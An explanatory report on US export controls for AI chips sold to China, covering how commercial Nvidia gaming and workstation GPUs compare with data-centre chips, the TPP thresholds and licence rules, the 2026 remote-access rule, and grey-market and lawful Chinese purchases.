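# How Chinese firms could use commercial GPUs to get round export controls, and what limits frontier training on them

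## What is a commercial GPU, and how does it differ from a data-centre chip?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but the same parallel arithmetic also suits neural networks, and GPUs have become the standard hardware for AI. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, sells graphics cards for desktop computers to gamers, designers and engineers. The term "commercial GPU" covers both gaming and workstation cards. Cloud companies and AI developers mostly buy data-centre GPUs, which Nvidia designs for servers and for linking in large numbers.

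The United States restricts the sale of advanced data-centre GPUs to China, but many commercial GPUs remain legal to sell there. A card is export-compliant if its specifications let a seller ship it to China without a US licence. Buying one is lawful, unlike smuggling in a restricted chip. According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report of October 2026, the three Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 3 million units of one export-compliant card, the RTX Pro 5500. The report relies on unnamed sources, and commercial deliveries are not due before 2027. How useful such cards are to an AI developer depends on the hardware and the job.

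### Training and inference

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. Pretraining is the first stage and, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* notes, needs the most computing power. Later stages use less data and shape the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions.

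Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. It has two stages, which place different demands on the chip. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, and the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight. Training also requires working backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This adds about 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per weight per token. A fairly small model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, therefore needs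 about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card would take more than six years to do this at its peak training speed, so developers spread training over many chips, which must constantly exchange results.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

Four properties of a chip decide how well it does these jobs: arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect.

According to Nvidia's developer documentation, most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. Modern Nvidia GPUs do this in special circuits called tensor cores, whose speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia rates its RTX Pro 6000 workstation card at 504 trillion operations per second (504 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The same card reaches 1,008 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 2,015 with 4-bit numbers, so a quoted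 speed means very little without its format. Manufacturers also often quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a grid and doubles the quoted speed. The speeds given here exclude it.

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on the chip. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 70 GB, so it fits on an 84 GB card but not a 32 GB one. Training needs several times more memory per weight than inference, because the chip must also store pending adjustments to the weights and intermediate results.

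Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads and writes its own memory, and it matters most in decode. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read essentially all of the weights. With the 70 GB model, this limits a card that reads 1,398 GB per second to at most 20 tokens per second, and a chip that reads 4,800 GB per second to about 69. An operator can raise total output by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once to generate a token for each of them. Prefill depends much more on arithmetic speed, because the chip can process every token in the prompt with a single read of the weights.

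Data-centre and commercial GPUs differ in their interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. The H200, a data-centre GPU, has both NVLink, Nvidia's own fast server link, and PCIe, the standard slot in ordinary computers. Nvidia lists NVLink at 900 GB per second and PCIe at 128 GB per second. Current commercial GPUs have only PCIe. This hardly matters for a model that fits on one card, but it is a serious handicap in large training runs.

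### One die in several products

A commercial GPU need not contain inferior silicon. Nvidia's GB202 die (the piece of silicon inside a chip package) has 92.2 billion transistors and 192 processing blocks, and Nvidia uses it in a range of cards with different numbers of blocks active. Tom's Hardware lists 188 active blocks in the RTX Pro 6000, 170 in both the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500, 156 in the China-only RTX Pro 6000D, and 110 in the RTX Pro 5000. Switching off blocks lets a manufacturer sell dies with small defects and differentiate cheap products from expensive ones.

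The 5090 and the Pro 5500 differ more in memory than in silicon. The 5090 has 32 GB, while the Pro 5500, a workstation card, has 84 GB but reads it 22% more slowly. Bandwidth is the width of the memory connection in bits, multiplied by the data rate of each line and divided by eight. For the 5090 this gives 512 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 GB per second. Tom's Hardware lists the Pro 5500 with a 448-bit connection running at 25 gigabits per second, which gives 1,400 GB per second. Nvidia's own figure is 1,398. The same memory chips would reach 1,568 at their standard 28 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware suggested that the speed was lowered because of heat, power or a wish to protect more expensive cards. The US bandwidth limit of 1.4 terabytes per second seems a more likely reason, and Tom's Hardware had pointed to that limit when discussing the 6000D, which has the same memory speed.

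Nvidia can also slow the arithmetic without removing any cores. When a tensor core multiplies 16-bit numbers, it adds the products to a running total, which it can hold in 16 or 32 bits. Training normally uses the 32-bit total because small errors otherwise accumulate. Nvidia rates the 5090 at 419 TFLOP/s with the 16-bit total and half that, 209.5, with the 32-bit one. The RTX Pro 6000 is equally fast with either. Dividing each card's faster figure by its number of blocks and its clock speed gives the same result for both, so the halving looks like a product decision rather than a limit of the die.

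The table compares these cards with the H100 and H200 data-centre GPUs. Arithmetic speeds are peak BF16 figures with 32-bit accumulation. The prices are a mix of launch, retail and reported order prices, and the H100 and H200 data sheets do not list prices.

| Chip | Peak BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest link | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 209.5 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5 | 575 W | $1,999 at launch |
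| RTX Pro 5500 (workstation) | — | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5 | 600 W | about $11,400 in reported Chinese orders |
| RTX Pro 6000D (China only) | — | 84 GB | about 1,398 GB/s | probably PCIe | 600 W | $6,500–8,000, reported before launch |
| RTX Pro 6000 (workstation) | 503.8 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5 | 600 W | $15,599 retail |
| H100 SXM (data centre) | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | up to 700 W | — |
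| H200 SXM (data centre) | 989 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | up to 700 W | — |

Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster still. Nvidia rates the full version, which joins two dies, at 15,000 TFLOP/s in its 4-bit format, about nine times the 5090's 1,676 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic.

An estimate of Chinese computing power would need the speeds of the two China-relevant workstation cards, the Pro 5500 and the 6000D, but these are missing. Tom's Hardware put question marks against the Pro 5500's clock speed and arithmetic rate, and it found no formal Nvidia specifications for the 6000D. Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026) reports that Nvidia's product page describes the Pro 5500's specifications as preliminary.

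Core count is not a reliable guide to the Pro 5500's AI speed. The card has as many cores as the 5090, but so does the RTX 5090D, an earlier gaming card for China, and figures in HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* imply that Nvidia cut that card's AI speed by about 29%. Tom's Hardware warns that Nvidia's China-only cards usually lose more AI speed than graphics speed. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 97 TFLOP/s for the 6000D, but this is of little help because it measures the card's general graphics arithmetic, not its tensor cores. Scaling the Pro 6000's BF16 speed down to the 6000D's core count and clock speed gives a ceiling of roughly 390 TFLOP/s for the 6000D, and the real figure may well be lower. Reuters, which saw product specifications, described the Pro 5500 as similar to the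 6000D in performance.

Data-centre GPUs have faster memory because they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor in the same package. Commercial cards use GDDR memory, which comes as separate chips soldered onto the board. GDDR has less total bandwidth but avoids the advanced packaging that HBM requires, so the cards are cheaper to produce.

Even so, the line between the two markets is partly a matter of marketing. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000 in workstation editions and in a Server Edition that it advertises as a data-centre platform, and all of them have the same 96 GB of GDDR memory.

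### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. In BF16 with a 32-bit total, one RTX 5090 counts as 209.5 / 989, or 0.21, of an H100, so a million of them count as about 210,000 H100s. With a 16-bit total, the same million cards count as about 420,000. Two published estimates may therefore differ by a factor of two only because they assume different arithmetic modes.

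The measure also leaves out memory and links. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth and will generate replies faster. The measure can understate the gaming card as well as overstate it. Five RTX 5090s roughly match one H100 in training arithmetic, but together they have twice its memory and 2.7 times its memory bandwidth. They could well be the better buy for a job that splits into independent pieces, such as serving a small model to many users. If a model has to span all five cards, though, data must move between separate pools of memory through the slow slot. The five cards also draw up to 2,875 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

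Real training runs also fall short of a chip's peak speed. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and H100-equivalents in effect assume that utilisation is the same on every chip. An estimate in H100-equivalents is best read as an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips could do. It does not show that a collection of commercial GPUs could match a purpose-built cluster with the same number of H100-equivalents.

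### Why buy a commercial GPU for AI?

Gaming cards differ from data-centre GPUs largely in price. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank IAPS written before GPT-5 appeared, found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered about three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. However, IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025, and five times faster by 2035. Gaming cards also fit poorly into server racks, and Nvidia's driver licence forbids their use in data centres. IAPS judged these practical problems manageable with substantial engineering effort.

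The same argument is much weaker for the Pro 5500. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 cost about $9.50 per TFLOP/s of BF16 training speed. If the Pro 5500 ran at the 5090's clock speed and were not subject to the halving described above, it would reach about 419 TFLOP/s and cost $27 per TFLOP/s at the reported order price. If Nvidia has slowed it to meet the export rules, the cost per TFLOP/s is higher. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* calculated that Chinese buyers would be paying about 5.7 times the 5090's launch price for the same GPU configuration, and that the extra memory explains nowhere near all of the gap. The buyer gets 84 GB on one card, enough for models too large to fit whole on a 5090. Lilly (2026) reported that, according to Nvidia's product page, the card can also be split into two isolated halves of 42 GB, which suits a company serving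 several smaller models.

Buyers are mostly paying for availability. The B300 is off limits to them, and Washington reviews sales of the H200 case by case. Reuters' account of the 6000D fits this explanation. When Nvidia launched that card in 2025, large Chinese firms showed little interest because they thought it expensive for its performance and hoped Washington would soon allow better chips. Those hopes faded, computing capacity stayed scarce, and a card of similar performance now attracts orders in the millions, primarily for inference. Supply is still limited, though. Stockton reported in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that Nvidia would deliver only some tens of thousands of the cards over the following few months.

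## Which of these cards may be sold to China?

US law sets numerical thresholds for chips instead of listing the graphics cards that may be sold to China. A card's status depends on its speed, its die area and the market its maker designed it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so they apply to Nvidia even though TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. The Chinese government separately decides what Chinese companies may import, and it has blocked cards that the US allowed.

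### The 2022 rule and the 2023 thresholds

BIS introduced its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China only if its processing performance reached 4,800, in the unit explained below, and its interconnect, which links it to other chips, reached 600 GB per second. Manufacturers could therefore sell fast chips to China without a licence by slowing the interconnect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the A800 and H800 among the China versions that Nvidia created by disabling interconnect channels or cores. Gaming cards needed no such changes. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2022, exceeded 4,800 but had no NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect.

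The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, the revision dropped the interconnect test and kept the old performance threshold. It also added a performance density measure to stop buyers from getting round the rule with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. BIS said it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

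The rule measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 419 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 419 × 16 = 6,704. Its 4-bit speed of 1,676 TFLOP/s gives the same TPP, 1,676 × 4 = 6,704.

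In the slower mode normally used for training, the 5090's TPP would be only 3,352, well below the threshold. But this figure does not count, because BIS's technical note, which CSET quotes, requires the processing rate to be taken at "its maximum value theoretically possible". Halving the card's training speed therefore brings Nvidia no legal benefit.

Performance density is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. The GB202 die in the 5090 measures about 750 square millimetres, so the card's density is about 8.9.

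The entry for advanced chips on the US control list has the number 3A090. Paragraph (a), which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and also those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph (b) covers a band of weaker chips. The consequences differ according to whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres:

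| TPP and performance density | For data centres | Not for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence required | Licence required, unless BIS accepts a notification |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence required | Outside 3A090 |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence required, unless BIS accepts a notification | Outside 3A090 |

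### Why the intended market matters

The right-hand column is based on a note to 3A090. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, 3A090 does not apply to a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Such a chip is exempt whatever its density.

If Nvidia slowed a GB202 die to a TPP of 4,750, its density would be about 6.3. A data-centre product with that die would need a licence, with no exception available, but a gaming or workstation card would need no licence under 3A090. To escape 3A090 as a data-centre product, the same die would have to stay below a TPP of about 2,400, roughly half the speed allowed for the gaming or workstation card.

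The test is how the maker designs and markets a card, and the buyer's use does not directly count. A workstation card does not legally become a data-centre chip just because a Chinese company puts it in a server rack. But if Nvidia sells workstation cards in very large numbers to cloud companies, BIS could treat the way Nvidia presents the cards to those customers as marketing for data centres. Cards with a density above 5.92 would then need a full licence.

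Faster gaming and workstation cards may qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes a chip from NAC only if it meets the thresholds of paragraph (a) and its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. An RTX 5090 therefore qualifies. A workstation edition of the RTX Pro 6000, whose TPP is about 8,061, also appears to qualify, but the Server Edition does not, because Nvidia advertises it for data centres.

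The exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance, and IAPS notes that BIS has discretion over whether the exception applies. BIS guidance requires the notice to state the chip's TPP and density and to include a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. Each notice may name only one final recipient and one end user, and no distributor may take part.

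These conditions suit a sale to one large company much better than the gaming market, where cards pass through distributors and shops to thousands of buyers. This is probably why Nvidia makes slower gaming cards for China instead of relying on the exception. NAC still appears to be in force after the rule changes of November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) names two licence exceptions that BIS abolished that month, and NAC is not one of them.

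### How Nvidia's cards followed the rules

Once the interconnect test was gone, the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,280, needed a licence or an accepted notification. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which has fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,710. In 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson complained to Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that "outdated" US controls cover gaming products released nearly half a decade ago, a description that fits the 4090.

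For the next generation, Nvidia kept all of the 5090's active cores in the RTX 5090D and instead cut its AI speed by about 29%, which lowers the TPP from 6,704 to about 4,750. The 5090D complied with the 2023 thresholds, but Nvidia replaced it in August 2025 with the RTX 5090D V2, which has the same TPP but less memory (24 GB), which is also slower.

| Card | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position under 3A090 |
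|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | about 5,280 | 1,008 GB/s | Licence or notification |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,710 | 1,008 GB/s | Outside |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 GB/s | Licence or notification |
| RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 1,792 GB/s | Outside |
| RTX 5090D V2 | about 4,750 | 1,344 GB/s | Outside |
| RTX Pro 6000, workstation editions | about 8,061 | 1,792 GB/s | Licence or notification |
| RTX Pro 6000D | — | about 1,398 GB/s | Reportedly compliant |
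| RTX Pro 5500 | — | 1,398 GB/s | Reportedly compliant |

The change to the V2 suggests a limit on memory bandwidth, which Tom's Hardware puts at 1.4 terabytes per second. The published 2023 thresholds contain no such limit. BIS's January 2026 rule sets a limit of 6.5 terabytes per second, but only as a condition for a more lenient review of licence applications.

BIS seems to have told chipmakers about the lower limit by letter. It can tell an individual company that a particular product needs a licence, and it does not normally publish these "is informed" letters. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia in this way about the H20, a data-centre chip for China that was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it good at decode. That month Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more would need a licence.

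Nvidia's three later cards for the Chinese market all have memory bandwidth below 1,400 GB per second, and two of them have 1,398. The best explanation is a limit of 1,400, although BIS did not publish it as a rule in 2025.

### How can the Pro 5500 be legal when the 5090 is not?

The two cards have the same number of cores, but 3A090 has no threshold for cores. Its threshold is based on operations per second, which Nvidia can reduce without disabling any cores, as it did with the 5090D. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that the US government does not currently restrict exports of the card, but does not explain why. Income Magazine's *China ar putea permite ByteDance şi Alibaba să cumpere noile cipuri Nvidia*, which relays a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, says some industry executives expected the card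 to fall outside the US restrictions, which is weaker evidence than a classification by BIS.

If the card is legal because of the note on civilian chips, its TPP must be below 4,800. TPP is TFLOP/s multiplied by bit length, so the card's unpublished speed must be below 300 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 600 in 8-bit and 1,200 in 4-bit. The same limits would apply to the RTX Pro 6000D if it relies on the same note. Its core count and clock speed alone would allow about 390 TFLOP/s in BF16, so Nvidia would have had to slow it by at least 23%.

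The Pro 5500, a legal card, could still be better for training than the restricted 5090. If it keeps its full speed with a 32-bit running total, as the RTX Pro 6000 does, it could train at just under 300 TFLOP/s (at most 0.30 of an H100), compared with 209.5 for the 5090. If Nvidia halves that speed, as it does on the 5090, the limit is 150 TFLOP/s (at most 0.15 of an H100).

Nvidia could also sell a Pro 5500 with a TPP above the 4,800 ceiling by notifying BIS of each sale. But BIS could then object to any large order, and the reported cut in memory speed suggests that Nvidia designed the card to need no permission.

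### Licences for the H200

Chips above the thresholds need a licence, and before 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and remains off limits.

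An application has to meet several conditions. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States, and sales to China may not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from the shipment. The recipient has to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 6000 both fall under the ceilings, so a seller could also seek licences for them on these terms. The lenient review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still apply a presumption of denial to exports to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia, even for a chip it might license for Alibaba in Hangzhou.

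In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly halted shipments of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Companies that had hoped to buy the H200 are left with slower cards, domestic chips and rented foreign capacity.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips often rented time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that imports of advanced AI chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose as data centres there began to sell computing power to Chinese customers. The practice looked lawful at the time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

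The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November 2026 and in force from 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers covered chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. The limit applies to single sites and to linked data centres that share workloads. National Law Review points out that an operator with chips already installed can come under the rule if it later begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit. An operator that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

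Systems that only recommend products, services or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run large shops and video services. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, such as chatbots.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-headquartered buyers if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

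Workstation cards built for China probably fall outside the rental rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers chips and equipment under 3A090 and its companion entries, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Cards that escape 3A090 because they are civilian and below 4,800 TPP should therefore not count towards the 12 million, however many a foreign data centre installs. This is an inference from reading the two texts together, and BIS could still dispute whether cards installed in a data centre are civilian.

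The November rule covers full-speed cards. A foreign data centre would exceed the limit by giving Chinese companies access to roughly 1,790 RTX 5090s or 1,490 RTX Pro 6000s. The NAC exception would not help, because no licence exceptions apply to the rental control unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review. The rule therefore gives Chinese companies another reason to prefer cards below 4,800 TPP, both at home and abroad.

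The legal status of older rental deals is less clear. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power, and it has told companies in breach to report themselves. Nvidia reportedly requires its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, which would keep them below the 50% threshold. But a data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that quota and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the new November rule allows without a licence.

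WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to do all of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it.

### Beijing's import decisions

American permission does not guarantee that a card can reach a Chinese data centre. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, which cites the Financial Times. Earlier guidance had targeted only the H20. *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes the aim as replacing American chips with domestic ones. It reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was disappointed but accepted that Nvidia can serve a market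 only if the country wants it to.

The ban makes it harder to attribute the 6000D's low early sales to its high price for its performance. The regulator was telling Chinese companies not to buy the card at about the same time, so those sales are weak evidence of what they would have bought if left to choose.

In May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly banned imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Beijing appears to view the RTX Pro 5500 more favourably. The Information reported in September 2026 that the industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies for their purchase plans and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. The big orders reported in October fit that report but do not prove that Beijing has given final approval. Imports will soon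 provide better evidence, since samples are due in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters as cited in NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*.

### What is lawful, and what is a violation?

A Chinese company that buys an RTX Pro 5500 through an ordinary sale can use it for AI without breaking US export law if 3A090 does not cover the card and no restriction applies to the buyer or the intended use. A buyer who puts gaming cards in a data centre in violation of the driver licence breaches a contract with Nvidia, but that breach is not itself an export violation.

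Selling an RTX 5090 to a customer in China is legal only with a licence or under a valid NAC notification. Sending the card through another country does not change this if the seller knows it will end up in China. The same controls apply to sales to overseas offices of firms headquartered in China, such as an office in Singapore. Data-centre chips such as the H200 can also reach China legally under a licence, but a smuggled H200 is illegal however its owner uses it. NDTV Profit reports that a contractor for the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion case over AI chips diverted to China.

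Even an export-compliant card can require a licence, for example if it is sold to a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, or for use in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 2,060 6000D cards would reach the 32-bit figure, based on the 97 TFLOP/s that Club386 gives for the card's general arithmetic, and they could fit in one large room.

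An exporter who knows that its cards are for such a machine may therefore need a licence, even though a single card can be shipped without one. It is less clear how BIS would treat a room of the same size in which each card processes users' questions independently, because the definition depends on whether the cards form a single system.

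## What have Chinese firms bought, and what do they use it for?

By late 2023, small Chinese workshops were rebuilding gaming cards for AI servers. China's largest technology companies have since ordered millions of workstation cards, but only a few thousand were due by the end of 2026.

### Rebuilding gaming cards for servers

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories were stripping thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month and moving their main components onto new circuit boards. Its sources were two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* says one factory handled about 1,000 cards in November 2023 and about 4,000 in December. The factory's customers were mainly public enterprises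 and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled better chips before the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Data Center Dynamics says the most popular card for rebuilding was the RTX 4090, which those rules had restricted.

These figures cover one factory over two months. At the December rate, the factory would produce 48,000 cards a year, less than 2% of the number of workstation cards that three large companies had reportedly ordered by October 2026.

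The factories rebuilt the cards because a gaming card fits badly in a server. A gaming card is designed for a roomy desktop case, where a thick cooler with three fans can blow air in several directions. A server holds several cards side by side in a shallow box, and its fans push air from front to back. A slimmer card with a "blower", a single fan that pushes air along the card and out at one end, suits that airflow and leaves room for more cards. The new board also moves the power connector to the end of the card, where a cable can reach it more easily.

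Rebuilding the card doesn't make its chip faster. The card still exchanges data with other cards through the PCIe slot, so it is no better suited to large training runs than before.

Some workshops also add memory. For its video *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, first released in August 2025, Gamers Nexus visited Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from dead cards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. For AI work, the extra memory can be more useful than a new cooler because it lets larger models fit on the card.

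Rebuilding has continued with newer cards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video from the Chinese site Bilibili in which robotic arms and automated soldering machines move RTX 5090 chips and their memory onto two-slot boards. The video is good evidence that someone had automated the process, but it shows little about how many cards were converted. In October 2026, *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), said that firms were still selling AI computing power from modified 5090s and custom servers.

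### Which of these cards arrived lawfully?

A card's status under the export rules depends on how it reached China, and a new board and cooler do not change that status. Some of the 4090s that the factories took apart in late 2023 had probably been imported lawfully, before the restriction took effect.

Workshops rebuild compliant cards too. In 2023 the factories were already testing the RTX 4090D, Nvidia's slower version for China. Its TPP is only about 11% below the 4090's, so the Financial Times's suggestion that it might be too weak to train large language models seems overstated. Morales described a blower version of the RTX 5090D, which complied with the published thresholds, and noted that Chinese manufacturers were using the card in AI training systems (*Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China*, May 2025).

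Nvidia launched the full RTX 5090 in 2025, well after the thresholds that cover it came into force, so China has no stock from before the restriction. Unless the exporter had a licence or BIS had accepted a notification, a full 5090 in China got there in breach of US law, either directly from the United States or through a third country.

In September 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia's 5090 was "readily available" on the Chinese grey market, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. Gamers Nexus interviewed middlemen in the trade and a US-based buyer who removed the GPUs from graphics cards and shipped the chips to Chinese companies, which violates US export law. It found that people in China treat the trade as an ordinary market.

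The restricted RTX 5090 could cost half as much as the lawful RTX Pro 6000D. Tom's Hardware found grey-market 5090s for as little as 25,000 yuan ($3,500), while the 6000D sold for about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). Buyers told Reuters that the 5090 also performed better, although it has much less memory.

By October 2026 the 5090's price in China had passed 50,000 yuan, roughly double its lowest price a year earlier. The commentary on Ifeng attributed the rise to demand for AI computing and to traders holding back stock. According to Stockton, Nvidia had also reportedly stopped making the card, which would raise the price even if demand stayed the same.

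Nvidia says that building data centres with smuggled products makes little technical or financial sense, because it services and supports only authorised ones. It told Reuters this in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported a black market in its B200 data-centre chip (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The argument is weaker for gaming cards, because they are simpler to install and the repair shops that Gamers Nexus visited offer some of the service that Nvidia withholds.

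There is no reliable count of smuggled 5090s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) relays an analyst note, posted on X by an industry leaker, that described Chinese inference computing as "largely dependent" on 5090s, Nvidia's older Hopper chips and some local chips. The note is at best weak evidence that many 5090s have been smuggled.

### The purchases of 2026

Chinese technology companies bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, the Financial Times reported in October, citing industry insiders. The cards were filling a gap that domestic chips could not. The main models were the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網, *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*).

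That account and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* are wrong to describe all three as compliant with US export controls. The 5090 is not, as Stockton's later article for the same outlet makes clear. The 6000D is compliant, and the Pro 5000 probably is too. The Pro 5000 has 110 active processing blocks to the RTX Pro 6000's 188, so at the same clock speed its TPP would be about 4,700, just below the threshold of 4,800.

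The figure of 1 million therefore includes both lawfully purchased cards and restricted ones, and without a breakdown by model it cannot be used to measure either.

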